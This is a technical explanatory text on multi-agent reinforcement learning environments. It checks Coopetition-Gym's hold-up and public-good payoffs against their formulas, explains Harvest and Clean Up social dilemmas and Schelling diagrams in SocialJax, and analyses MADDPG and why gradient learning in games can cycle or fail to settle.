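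Coopetition-Gym concludes that independent learning amplifies the difference in power and that centralised training gives more balanced outcomes. The weak partner gets more under MAPPO than under IPPO (64.2 against 52.4), while the strong partner gets slightly less. But the conclusion is still a hypothesis to test again, because the results come from five training runs per algorithm with no measure of variation between runs, and the returns do not match the payoff formula. In *Benchmark Results*, Pant and Yu (2026) say that comprehensive results for all 20 environments are forthcoming.

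### Is there a dilemma in the payoffs?

If the strong partner contributes a and the weak partner contributes b, the printed payoffs for one step are

strong partner: 120 − a + 20·ln(1 + a) + 0.60·B

weak partner: 80 − b + 20·ln(1 + b) + 0.40·B

where B is the joint bonus. Coopetition-Gym's *Theoretical Foundations* defines the bonus as a complementarity parameter times the geometric mean of the contributions. The parameter is 0.6 in this environment, so B = 0.6·√(ab). The package's function for the joint bonus, which Coopetition-Gym's *Value Functions Module* documents, also uses the plain geometric mean.

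Leaving trust aside, each partner should raise its contribution until the last unit returns exactly the 1 that it costs. This gives two equations:

20/(1 + a) + 0.18·√(b/a) = 1

20/(1 + b) + 0.12·√(a/b) = 1

The solution is a = 23.2 and b = 21.8. Coopetition-Gym instead puts the equilibrium at about (45, 30). At that point, the strong partner gives up 1 for its last unit and gets back only 0.58, so it would do better by contributing less.

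The documented payoffs differ from the formula in direction as well as size.

| Contributions (strong, weak) | Documented payoffs | Documented total | Payoffs from the formula | Total from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.2, 21.8 | not listed | not listed | 168.6, 126.1 | 294.8 |
| 45, 30 | 95, 68 | 163 | 164.8, 127.5 | 292.3 |
| 70, 50 | 125, 92 | 217 | 156.6, 122.8 | 279.4 |
| 90, 65 | 138, 105 | 243 | 147.8, 117.1 | 264.9 |
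| 120, 80 | 145, 112 | 257 | 131.2, 111.4 | 242.6 |

In the documented figures, the total rises with every increase in contributions, and full contribution beats the equilibrium by 58%. Under the formula, the total falls, and full contribution is 18% worse than the equilibrium. The formula's highest possible total is 295.5, when each partner contributes about 27.6, which is only a quarter of one percent above the equilibrium. Adding the interdependence weights does not reproduce the documented pattern, since the sum of the two partners' rewards also falls at each step down the table.

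The result depends on the bonus formula. If the bonus is √(ab), without the 0.6, the best total is still only about 1% above the equilibrium. But TrustDilemma-v0 uses a bonus that also grows when both partners contribute a large fraction of their endowments. With that bonus and a parameter of 0.6, the equilibrium is near (32, 26) and its total of 311 is about 9% below the 341 from full contribution, which is a real dilemma. These calculations rely only on the printed formulas, so running the released code with a few pairs of contributions would show which bonus the code uses.

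With the plain geometric mean, as in the Samsung–Sony game, two selfish learners that reach the one-step equilibrium collect more than 99% of the payoff available in that step while contributing only 19% and 27% of their endowments. The strong partner also has very little power to exploit the weak one, because if the strong partner contributes nothing, the weak one loses only its share of the bonus, which is 5.4 out of 126 at the equilibrium.

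### How the exit rule changes the game

The exit rule gives the strong partner a much larger reason to contribute than the payoffs do. Under the printed rule, the strongest possible negative signal lowers the weak partner's trust by

0.35 × (1 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 56%

of its current level. Starting at 0.55, trust falls to 0.24, then 0.11, then 0.05, so the third such step in a row ends the episode. As in the Samsung–Sony environment, a shortfall of only 2 may do almost as much damage as a large one.

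A strong partner that plays the one-step equilibrium contributes 23, below its baseline of 42, and would lose its partner after three steps. With a partner that contributes 28, dropping from 42 to 23 earns it about 4 more per step, but keeping that partner earns it more than 160 per step for the remaining 97 steps. A strong partner that looks ahead should therefore contribute about 42 until shortly before the end.

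The weak partner does not face this pressure, because the strong partner's distrust never ends the episode. Ignoring any direct effect of trust on payoffs, the weak partner's best reply to 42 is to contribute about 23. The strong partner then gets about 4 less per step than in the one-step equilibrium, and the weak partner gets about 2 more. The exit rule therefore gives the weak partner the better bargaining position, although the environment is supposed to show that partner's weakness.

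Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Classes* calls the exit threshold a credible commitment, but it is credible only because the program enforces it automatically. The weak partner does not choose to leave, and it loses a payoff of at least 80 for every step remaining when the episode ends. The exit is meant to represent events such as finding another partner or going to court, but the game gives no reward for any of them. A supplier with no alternative would usually stay and accept bad terms.

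### Dependence or concern?

The weak partner's interdependence weight of 0.85 is meant to represent how much it needs the strong partner. Coopetition-Gym's *Parameter Reference* recommends weights from 0.60 to 0.85 for a critical supplier with few alternatives, and higher weights for the only provider of something essential. But once the weight enters the reward, the weak partner acts as if it cares about the strong partner's profits, as Sony does about Samsung's.

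This is a serious problem for a model of hold-up, as the investment example shows. An investor that keeps half the value and cares only about its own payoff invests 25. If it adds 0.85 times its partner's payoff to its reward, it maximises 18.5√k − k and invests about 86. The surplus rises from 75 to 99, so the underinvestment almost disappears, but the investor's own payoff falls from 25 to 7 while its partner's rises from 50 to 92.5.

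In the economic theory, a more dependent partner has a worse alternative and a weaker bargaining position, so it invests less. It invests more under Coopetition-Gym's partly shared reward. This also happens in PartnerHoldUp-v0, although the effects are tiny. With the weights included, the one-step equilibrium moves to 24.9 for the strong partner and 26.2 for the weak one, so the weak partner now contributes more despite its smaller endowment and smaller share of the bonus. Its payoff falls by about 0.1 and the strong partner's rises by about 0.8.

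Pant and Yu treat a weight as describing how one firm's welfare depends on the other's payoff through shared production, subsidies between the firms or exposure to the same risks. A supplier with one customer has good reason to want that customer to stay in business, but the benefit comes from future orders, which belong in the supplier's own payoff.

Training under the private reward avoids the problem but removes most of what makes the weak partner dependent. The weak partner is still left with a smaller endowment, a smaller share of the bonus and a faster loss of trust, but none of these means that it would do badly elsewhere.

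### What a faithful version needs

Investments in PartnerHoldUp-v0 are never sunk, because each contribution pays off in the same step and both partners receive new endowments in the next. A supplier that gets a poor return can stop contributing immediately without losing an asset. Only trust and reputation carry over between steps. The 60–40 split of the bonus is permanent, so the buyer can never renegotiate it.

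A faithful hold-up environment would have the supplier first make an investment that lasts for many steps and is worth less outside the relationship. The buyer would then offer a price, and the supplier would either accept it or sell elsewhere for less. Each agent's reward should be its own payoff, so that the supplier depends on the buyer because its alternatives are poor, not because it is concerned for the buyer.

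Coopetition-Gym already has some parts of a hold-up environment in its other environments. In GiftExchange-v0, an employer commits to a wage, and a worker sees it before choosing how much effort to make. A hold-up environment could use the same order of moves. In CooperativeNegotiation-v0, two proposals that differ by no more than 10 form a binding agreement, with a penalty for breaking it, which could be the basis for a version with contracts. Neither environment's description includes a lasting investment that is worth less to anyone else.

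The investment example can also be used to test whether a version of the environment is faithful. Suppose the buyer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the supplier can get a fraction λ of the asset's value elsewhere. A selfish buyer offers only that much, so the supplier should invest 100λ². That is 100 if the asset is worth as much elsewhere, 25 if it is worth half as much, and nothing if it is worthless elsewhere. If the parties can agree beforehand on a binding price for an investment of 100, the supplier should invest 100 in all three cases. If learning agents invest too little in every case, even with a contract, they have a learning problem, and their low investment is not evidence of hold-up.

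## How do shared-resource environments work?

In a shared-resource environment, each agent's choices affect everyone who uses the resource. These environments come in two kinds. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is a stock that anyone can draw on and that overuse destroys, and the danger is that agents take too much. A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it, and the danger is that agents give too little. In the irrigation game in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, each farmer earns $22 if all of them contribute and nothing if none do, but a farmer always earns more by not contributing, whatever the others decide.

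An agent that stands still does not deplete a fishery, but in an irrigation scheme it free-rides on the maintenance others do. A policy that has learned almost nothing can therefore look cooperative in the first kind of environment and selfish in the second.

### A stock that doubles

Suppose five agents share a stock of 100 units. After each round's harvest, whatever is left doubles, up to a maximum of 100. If each agent takes 10, the remaining 50 units grow back to 100, and the group can repeat this forever. Any larger constant harvest would eventually exhaust the stock.

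Suppose one agent takes 20 per round while the others still take 10. The stock is 80 at the start of the second round and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents try to take 60. If they divide the last 40 units in proportion to the amounts they tried to take, the greedy agent ends up with 53.3 over the three rounds and each of the others with 26.7, and nothing is left to grow back. An agent in a restrained group would have 50 after five rounds and 60 after six, so it would not overtake the greedy agent's total until the sixth round.

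A single lapse destroys the stock if everyone then goes back to taking 10. The stock falls from 100 to 80, 60 and 20, and runs out in the fourth round. The group can restore the stock to 100 right after the lapse by taking only 30 units in the second round, or 6 each. Even though the greedy agent shares in this repair, it still gains from the lapse, with 26 units after two rounds instead of 20, while each of the others has 16 instead of 20.

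### Commons Harvest

Commons Harvest replaces the single stock with patches of apples on a grid. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Marco Janssen and colleagues, 2010) developed the underlying task for experiments with people. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-Pool Resource Appropriation* (Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) turned it into a learning environment. The rules below come from *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of nine environments that run on graphics processors.

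Seven agents move around the grid. Each sees an area of 11 by 11 squares and receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. A collected apple can grow back on its square, with a probability that depends on the number of other apples within a radius of two squares. The probability in each step is 2.5% with three or more apples nearby, 0.5% with two, 0.1% with one and zero with none, so a patch that loses its last apple never recovers.

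A small example shows how much restraint is worth. Imagine a patch of five squares in the shape of a plus sign, so that each square is within range of all the others. If the agents always kept the patch at a given level, it would produce apples at these rates:

| Apples left in the patch | Empty squares | Chance that each regrows per step | New apples per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.5% | 25 |
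| 3 | 2 | 2.5% | 50 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5% | 15 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with the patch to itself and enough time would leave three apples unpicked. In a group, an agent that takes one of those three gets a reward of 1 immediately, while everyone who uses the patch shares the loss of later growth. Leaving the apple also achieves nothing if another agent picks it a moment later.

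Agents can zap one another with a beam that sends the target back to a starting point. The map has three versions, and zapping matters most in the two with rooms. Harvest: Open has no internal walls. Harvest: Closed has two rooms with one entrance each, so a single agent can guard a room and save its apples for later. Harvest: Partnership gives each room two entrances, so guarding one takes two agents that can rely on each other. A well-guarded room is no longer a common pool, because the apples its guards leave will still be there for them to collect.

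### Clean Up

*Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Clean Up, which is mainly a public-good problem. Seven agents again receive 1 for each apple, but the apples grow in an orchard whose yield depends on how clean a nearby river is. In the version by Guo and colleagues, the river stays clean for the first 50 steps. After that, each step has a 50% chance of polluting another tile of the river. An agent can clean up a little pollution with each cleaning action, but it earns no direct reward for doing so.

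Apple growth is fastest when pollution is at or below a lower threshold, and stops when it reaches an upper one. In between, the growth probability is

P = α · (upper − pollution)/(upper − lower)

where α is the maximum and pollution is the fraction of river tiles that are dirty. If the thresholds were 0 and 40%, for example, a river that was 10% polluted would give three-quarters of the maximum growth. (The published description swaps the labels of the two thresholds. Read literally, it makes apples grow best in a filthy river.)

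An agent that cleans gives up time it could have spent picking apples, and agents in the orchard collect most of the apples that its cleaning produces. The group has to clean about one tile every two steps to stop pollution from rising. Guo and colleagues found that at least three agents must clean before any apples grow, so an agent that tries cleaning on its own sees no benefit to itself or the group.

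### The definition of a sequential social dilemma

Cooperating is a single action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Harvest it means leaving the right apples over hundreds of steps. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea of a social dilemma to such games with a definition for two players, which Hughes and colleagues generalised to larger groups.

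Suppose each of N agents follows either a cooperating policy or a defecting one. Let C(k) be the average return of an agent that cooperates when k of the others do, and D(k) its average return if it defects instead. The game is a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

- C(N − 1) > D(0): agents do better when all cooperate than when all defect.
- C(N − 1) > C(0): an agent does better cooperating with everyone than cooperating alone.
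- D(k) > C(k) when k is small, which is called fear, or when k is large, which is called greed, or both.

An agent may defect out of fear that others will exploit it, or out of greed, to exploit them. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, while Chicken has only greed. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Neither wants to leave a partner who is sure to help, so the only motive to defect is fear.

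Guo and colleagues' definition differs in one detail. Its conditions for fear and greed compare cooperators and defectors within the same group, which is too weak a test. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of reward by contributing, but its contribution gives every agent, including itself, 2 units. In any mixed group, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators, so the conditions hold. But each agent makes a net gain of 1 by contributing, so there is no dilemma. The conditions should instead compare what one agent earns by cooperating with what it earns by defecting, while the other agents' choices stay the same.

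### How to read a Schelling diagram

A Schelling diagram has two lines, one showing what an agent earns by cooperating and the other what it earns by defecting, plotted against the number of other agents that cooperate. The economist Thomas Schelling used such diagrams in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), and Pérolat and colleagues applied them to learned policies.

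Suppose "cooperate" means always taking 10 and "defect" means always taking 20, with the same proportional division when the stock runs short. Over ten rounds, the doubling stock gives the following values.

| Others who take 10 | Return from taking 10 | Return from taking 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 24.4 |
| 2 | 18.6 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 53.3 |

Each agent earns 100 if all cooperate by showing restraint, and 20 if all defect. The defecting line is higher at the left end of the diagram, so agents have a reason to defect out of fear that the others will. The cooperating line is higher at the right end, so they have no reason to defect out of greed when the others cooperate. The lines cross between three and four other cooperators, so an agent earns more by cooperating only if all the others do too.

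Shortening the game from ten rounds to five changes only the return from universal restraint, which drops from 100 to 50. That is less than the 53.3 from defecting against four cooperators, so players now have a reason to defect out of greed as well as fear, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the rules for harvesting and regrowth are the same. A designer who shortens episodes to save computing time can change the dilemma without noticing.

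### Checking that a grid world is a dilemma

A designer cannot calculate the lines for Harvest or Clean Up in this way, because nobody can write down a single definitive cooperating policy. Leibo and colleagues trained many policies and sorted them by a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fired its beam. Guo and colleagues sort policies by how they were trained, taking cooperators from groups trained on a common reward and defectors from groups trained on individual rewards. They then mix the two in every proportion, run 30 episodes and plot the average returns.

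The diagrams show fear in all three Harvest maps. In Harvest: Open, a single defector can severely reduce everyone else's returns by taking the last apple in a patch. In Harvest: Closed, doing the same damage requires more than one defector, because a lone defector that empties one room must still find its way into the other. Clean Up shows greed, because a defector can pick apples while others clean.

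The other environments have simpler rules:

| Environment | Rules | Main motive in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Any coin pays its collector 1, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 | Fear |
| Coop Mining | Iron pays 1 to a lone miner; gold pays 8 to each of two to four miners who work together | Greed |
| Mushrooms | Red pays the eater 1; green pays 2, split among all; blue pays 3, split among the others; orange costs everyone 0.2 | Fear |
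| Gift Refinement | Giving a token away triples it, up to two times | Fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Agents collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, then meet and receive payoffs based on what they hold | Greed |

These results do not always match the textbook games that Guo and colleagues assign to the environments. They list Coop Mining as a Stag Hunt, which should have fear without greed, and Mushrooms as Chicken, which should have greed without fear. The diagrams show the opposite in both cases, so an environment's name or story does not reliably indicate its incentives.

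The diagrams depend on which two policies the designer trained. Guo and colleagues report that an agent in Coins does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates. But every coin gives its collector a reward of 1, so an agent should gain by also picking up nearby coins of its partner's colour if the partner collects only its own colour and does not retaliate. The diagram shows no such gain, probably because the trained defectors collected coins inefficiently.

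The ten-round stock game has the same problem. Its diagram shows no greed, but it leaves out an agent that takes 10 for nine rounds and 60 in the last, when there is no future stock to protect. Against four restrained partners, this agent earns 150, compared with 100 for cooperating throughout.

Fear may also be exaggerated because the cooperators trained only with other cooperators and had not encountered groups with several defectors during training. Guo and colleagues observed that cooperators in Harvest: Open tended to hold back from picking apples even when a defector was stripping the patches. Their low returns partly reflect this poor response, and a better-trained cooperator might lose less.

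A designer can reduce these problems by training a new agent on its own payoff against a fixed group of cooperators. If it earns more than a cooperator would in its place, the game has greed, whatever the first diagram showed. Training another new agent against a fixed group of defectors shows whether cooperating with them can earn more than defecting. If either agent fails to find a higher-earning policy, that is weaker evidence, because the agent may have learned badly.

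### What changes when agents share rewards

Guo and colleagues also tested how much reward agents need to share before they cooperate. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. Apart from a constant factor, this is the partly shared reward from the coopetition environments, with the same interdependence weight for every partner:

D = (1 − s) / (s · (n − 1))

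D is 0 when each agent keeps its own reward and 1 when rewards are fully shared. In a two-agent game, an agent that keeps four-fifths of its payoff has D = 0.25. The table lists mean returns for IPPO, the independent-learning algorithm. These appear to be group totals, because one agent could not collect 1,780 apples in a 1,000-step episode of Clean Up.

| Environment | D = 0 | D = 0.25 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.75 | D = 1 |
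|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
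| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

Sharing raises returns in every environment, but the amount needed varies widely. Coop Mining gets almost all the benefit at D = 0.25, while Gift Refinement needs full sharing. Guo and colleagues conclude that Harvest: Open also needs full sharing but 0.75 is enough for the maps with rooms. This conclusion relies on a cut-off of 95% of the best return, but Harvest: Open reaches 94% at 0.75, a shortfall smaller than the spread between runs. The results at D = 0.25 are better evidence that walls help, since sharing at that level nearly triples the return in Harvest: Closed and barely changes it in Harvest: Open.

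In Clean Up, agents with private rewards collect essentially nothing, and full sharing produces only about half as much (970 ± 90) as D = 0.5 (1,780 ± 340). The gap is larger than the spread at D = 0.5. Guo and colleagues suggest two reasons why full sharing does worse. When every agent receives the same average, it is hard to learn which action earned the reward, and an agent can receive its share without doing any work. The result under full sharing therefore can't be assumed to be the best a group can do, even though full sharing rewards agents for maximising the group's total.

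Another of their baselines, social value orientation, gives each agent a target angle between 0° and 90° for the balance between its own payoff and the others' average, and subtracts a penalty from its reward for missing the target. Guo and colleagues call 0° individualistic, but it is closer to spite than to selfishness, because an agent with this target is penalized whenever the others earn anything. In Mushrooms, groups with this target earned 6, compared with 232 for groups with private rewards alone.

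At 90°, an agent is penalized for its own earnings, which can make it too restrained. In Harvest: Open, Guo and colleagues measure cooperation by the number of apples left on the map. Agents at 90° left about 38, compared with 24 for IPPO agents with a common reward, but their return was only 255. A group that never picked an apple would get the best possible score on this measure and a return of zero. The measure helps detect overharvesting, such as when agents with private rewards leave fewer than one apple, but it needs to be read together with the return.

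Speed is the main practical advantage of SocialJax. Guo and colleagues estimate that a billion steps of Coins take about 3 hours in SocialJax, compared with 150 to 1,300 hours using public training code for Melting Pot 2.0, the earlier suite from which they derived most of their environments. Drawing a Schelling diagram requires training at least two populations and testing every mixture, so faster simulation makes this kind of check much easier to run.

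### A public good with a formula

Coopetition-Gym's *TeamProduction-v0* documents a public-good environment simple enough to solve by hand. Four agents each choose a contribution a between 0 and 50, at a cost of 1 per unit. If S is the total contribution, the team produces 25·S^0.7 and divides it equally. Each agent's payoff is therefore

payoff = 6.25·S^0.7 − a

A selfish agent raises its contribution until the last unit returns exactly the 1 that it costs:

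4.375·S^(−0.3) = 1

This gives S = 4.375^(10/3), or about 137. If the agents contribute equally, each contributes about 34 and earns about 161. The group gains four times as much from an extra unit as the contributor does, so the best total contribution for the group is far above the maximum possible, 200. At the optimum, every agent therefore contributes 50 and earns 205.

In their benchmark paper, Pant and Yu put the equilibrium at 3.53 each. Coopetition-Gym instead lists 6.8 at equilibrium and 18.4 at the optimum. Neither set of numbers fits the payoff formula:

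| Contribution by each agent | Where the number comes from | Return to an agent on its last unit | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.53 | Benchmark paper, equilibrium | 1.98 | 36 |
| 6.8 | Documentation, equilibrium | 1.62 | 56 |
| 18.4 | Documentation, optimum | 1.20 | 108 |
| 34.2 | Solution of the equation | 1.00 | 161 |
| 50 | Maximum contribution | 0.89 | 205 |

When every agent contributes 3.53, an agent that contributes another unit gives up 1 and gets back almost 2, so it has a selfish reason to contribute more. If it raised its contribution to 50 while the others stayed at 3.53, its payoff would rise from 36 to 61. Even the documented optimum is below what selfish agents would contribute.

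Part of the error comes from the report on collective action and loyalty, where Pant and Yu derive the formula. They correctly find the total contribution but then present it as each member's contribution, without dividing by the number of members. This does not explain the 3.53, since the printed formula gives 137 with these settings. The report also contains an arithmetic error in an example with six people who can each contribute up to 10. It gives 3.5^3.33 as 0.62, but the correct value is about 65. Dividing by six gives nearly 11 each, so selfish members would all contribute the maximum and the example has no free-riding.

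The wrong reference point would badly distort scores. Pant and Yu treat the equilibrium return as a lower bound in this group of environments and interpret any higher return as a sign of a more cooperative outcome. If the bound used 3.53, four perfectly selfish agents at the true equilibrium would score 344% above it. Coopetition-Gym also flags agents as free-riders when they contribute less than 30% of the maximum, but selfish agents that split the equilibrium total equally each contribute 68%, so it would flag none of them.

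The equation also fixes only the total contribution, so in another equilibrium one agent contributes nothing and the other three contribute about 46 each. The free-rider earns 196 and the others earn 150 each. The average payoff is 161, the same as under equal sharing.

A small amount of reward sharing removes the problem. If an agent's reward also includes each teammate's reward with weight D, the return on the last unit it contributes is multiplied by 1 + 3D. Without sharing, this return is 0.89 at the maximum contribution, so any D above about 0.04 makes full contribution the equilibrium. Researchers would therefore learn little about incentives from comparing partly and fully shared rewards in this environment, since both lead to the same equilibrium for almost any weight.

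These results apply to the payoff formula given in both the benchmark paper and the documentation. An appendix to the paper instead bases output on the geometric mean of contributions and adds a bonus once contributions pass half the total endowment. The environment reports its own equilibrium and team output at each step, so running it with four contributions of 34 would show which formula the released code uses and whether its reference point is correct.

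## Why does learning in these environments fail to settle?

At an equilibrium, selfish agents have no reason to change their policies, but agents that learn by trial and error may never reach one. They can circle it, move away from it, or settle somewhere else. Part of the problem comes from noisy and outdated experience, and better algorithms can reduce that part. The rest comes from how the agents' incentives interact, and it remains even when every agent knows exactly which small change to its policy would most improve its return.

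### A partner that keeps changing

Single-agent learning algorithms usually assume that the environment is stationary, meaning that an action in a given situation always has the same probability of leading to each result. In independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of the environment, but they are learning too. When their policies change, those probabilities change, so the environment is non-stationary from each agent's point of view.

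Suppose a foraging robot can wait beside a large item, for a reward of 1 if its partner comes to help, or collect a small item for a reward of 0.4. Early in training the partner comes 80% of the time, so waiting is better. Later the partner learns to collect small items and comes only 20% of the time, so waiting earns just 0.2 on average. Many algorithms keep past experience in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. If half the buffer dates from the earlier period, the robot estimates that its partner comes half the time, and it keeps waiting. The older records are accurate but no longer reflect how the partner behaves. A shorter buffer would be more up to date but would give the robot less data to learn from.

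### How MADDPG uses the other agents' actions

MADDPG, the algorithm Lowe and colleagues introduced with the particle environment, relies on the environment's rules staying fixed while the agents' policies change. If one robot waits and the other comes, they collect the item, whatever policies led them to do so. The probability of the next state is therefore stationary given all the agents' actions, but not given only one agent's action.

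Each agent has two neural networks. Its actor chooses actions from the agent's own observations. Its critic, which exists only during training, estimates the agent's return from the observations and actions of all the agents. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act, with some random noise, and the program stores everyone's observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer.
2. For a sample of stored steps, the program computes a target for each agent's critic. The target is the agent's reward plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next step, assuming that all agents then follow slowly updated copies of their current policies.
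3. Each critic moves its estimates towards its targets.
4. Each actor changes its policy in the direction that most increases its own critic's estimate.

Because every agent has its own critic, the agents can have conflicting rewards. In the foraging example, the critic can learn from both old and new records that waiting earns a reward of 1 if the partner comes and 0 if it does not. But to choose well, the robot also needs an estimate of how likely the partner is to come now. MADDPG solves only part of this problem. The targets in step 2 use nearly current policies, but step 4 evaluates an agent's new action alongside the other agents' stored actions, which may be out of date.

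In the cooperative communication task, the listener reached its target in 84.0% of episodes with MADDPG and 32.0% with DDPG, the independent-learning algorithm it builds on. In predator-prey, MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. The advantage was much smaller in cooperative navigation with six agents, where the average distances to the landmarks were almost identical (3.345 and 3.350) and MADDPG had 14% fewer collisions. None of these tasks is mixed-motive, so the results are weak evidence about mixed-motive games.

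Lowe and colleagues also trained some agents with several policies each, picking one at random for every episode, so that their opponents could not adapt to a single policy. In physical deception, an adversary trained this way occupied the goal for an average of 5.55 frames against ordinary agents, compared with 4.25 for an ordinary adversary.

Adding agents can also make useful updates rarer. Suppose N agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and all receive a reward of 1 if everyone chooses 1 and zero otherwise. A simple policy-gradient method samples one set of actions and makes those actions more likely in proportion to the reward. The agents take a step in the right direction only if they all choose 1, which has a probability of 0.5^N, or 25% for two agents and about 0.1% for ten. Otherwise the reward is zero, and the update leaves their policies unchanged.

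Lowe and colleagues state this result for a slightly different game, in which the agents are rewarded whenever all their actions match, but their proof covers only the version where everyone must choose 1. In the matching game, the true gradient is zero at the starting point, because 0 and 1 are equally good when the others choose at random. In the version the proof covers, even a perfect critic that takes all the actions as input does not remove the difficulty. An agent's choice affects the reward only when the other N − 1 agents in the sample all chose 1, so the critic merely doubles the probability of an informative sample.

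### Exact gradients can still spiral

Suppose now that the agents have no noise and no outdated records, and that each knows its exact gradient, the direction in which its payoff rises fastest. Player 1 chooses a number x and player 2 chooses a number y. They maximise

player 1: (1 − m)·xy − m·(x² + y²)/2

player 2: −(1 − m)·xy − m·(x² + y²)/2

The x² + y² terms are the common-interest part of the game, because both players want the two numbers to be close to zero. The xy terms are the conflict part. The game is purely competitive at m = 0 and purely cooperative at m = 1, and its only equilibrium is x = y = 0 for every m.

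The gradients are (1 − m)y − mx for player 1 and −(1 − m)x − my for player 2. If both players move at the same time with a step size, or learning rate, of η, then

new x = (1 − ηm)·x + η(1 − m)·y

new y = (1 − ηm)·y − η(1 − m)·x

Squaring both lines and adding them makes the terms in xy cancel:

new x² + new y² = [(1 − ηm)² + η²(1 − m)²]·(x² + y²)

Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by the number in square brackets. The players converge only if that number is below 1, which is the same as

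η < 2m / (m² + (1 − m)²)

The table shows this limit, along with the distance from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps for players that start at a distance of 1.

| m | Step size must be below | Distance with η = 0.1 | Distance with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | almost 0 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.003 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 49 | 0.95 |
| 0 | no step size works | 145 | 1.05 |

At m = 0, the players always move at a right angle to the line from them to the equilibrium. Infinitely small steps would take them around a circle, but any finite step ends slightly outside it, so they spiral outwards. The common-interest part pulls them inwards, but when this pull is weak, it overcomes the outward drift only if the steps are small.

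A fixed learning rate therefore favours some mixtures of motives over others. A rate of 0.1 works well at m = 0.5 but fails at m = 0.01. A rate of 0.01 is stable in both games, but at m = 0.01 it covers only 5% of the distance in 1,000 steps. If a benchmark uses the same rate everywhere, an algorithm may appear to handle cooperation but not competition when the problem is its step size.

The limit also depends on details unrelated to motives. Multiplying every payoff by ten divides the limit by ten. If the players take turns, so that player 2 responds to player 1's new x, the limit becomes 2 for every m above zero. At m = 0, players who take turns circle without spiralling outwards. In most environments the actions have upper and lower bounds, so unstable learners swing between extremes instead of moving away forever. Without bounds, the numbers can eventually become too large for the software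 to represent.

Learning rates can also determine where agents settle. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 agents that played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another and followed their exact gradients. Each agent's strategy consisted of its chances of cooperating after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the whole population ended up defecting. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and also cooperates after about half of all defections, and payoffs were close to the best possible.

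Whether agents learn to cooperate depends on how much others reward them for it. In this game, cooperating benefits an agent only if it raises the other player's chance of cooperating by more than half. The initial strategies were random and, on average, did not respond this strongly, so agents learned to cooperate less. Slow learners changed little, and many still reliably returned cooperation by the time the population had stopped forgiving defection. From then on, agents benefited from cooperating with them.

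### What theorists have ruled out

A single agent that follows its gradient keeps improving one objective, so it cannot return to a point it has left. When agents have different payoffs, each follows the gradient of a different objective, and their combined movement need not improve any of them. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) points out that such learners can cycle forever or behave chaotically. The gradients of a two-player game can reproduce the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a permanent cycle. Those of a three-player game can reproduce the Lorenz system, where tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different paths.

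Mazumdar and colleagues also prove that gradient learners almost never reach some equilibria, even with exact gradients and small steps. Suppose one player chooses x, the other chooses y, and both maximise 2xy − (x² + y²)/2. Neither can gain by moving alone from x = y = 0, so this is an equilibrium. But if x and y both rise slightly, each player gains by raising its own number further, so they move away from the equilibrium. They reach it only if they start with x exactly equal to −y, which has zero probability for a random start. Both players' payoffs rise as they move away in this game, but leaving an equilibrium does not always benefit both players.

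Mazumdar and colleagues estimated how common such equilibria are in games where two controllers steer the same simple system and each minimises its own cost. They sampled 1,000 random systems for each setting of the costs. In the worst setting, about a quarter of the games had a global equilibrium that gradient learners would almost surely avoid.

Learners can also settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 maximises −x² − 3xy and player 2 maximises xy + y²/2. Simultaneous gradient steps smaller than 1 converge to x = y = 0. But when x is 0, player 2's payoff is y²/2, so y = 0 is its worst choice. Player 2 stays there because whenever y moves away from zero, player 1 changes x in a way that pushes y back. A flat training curve therefore does not prove that the agents have found best responses.

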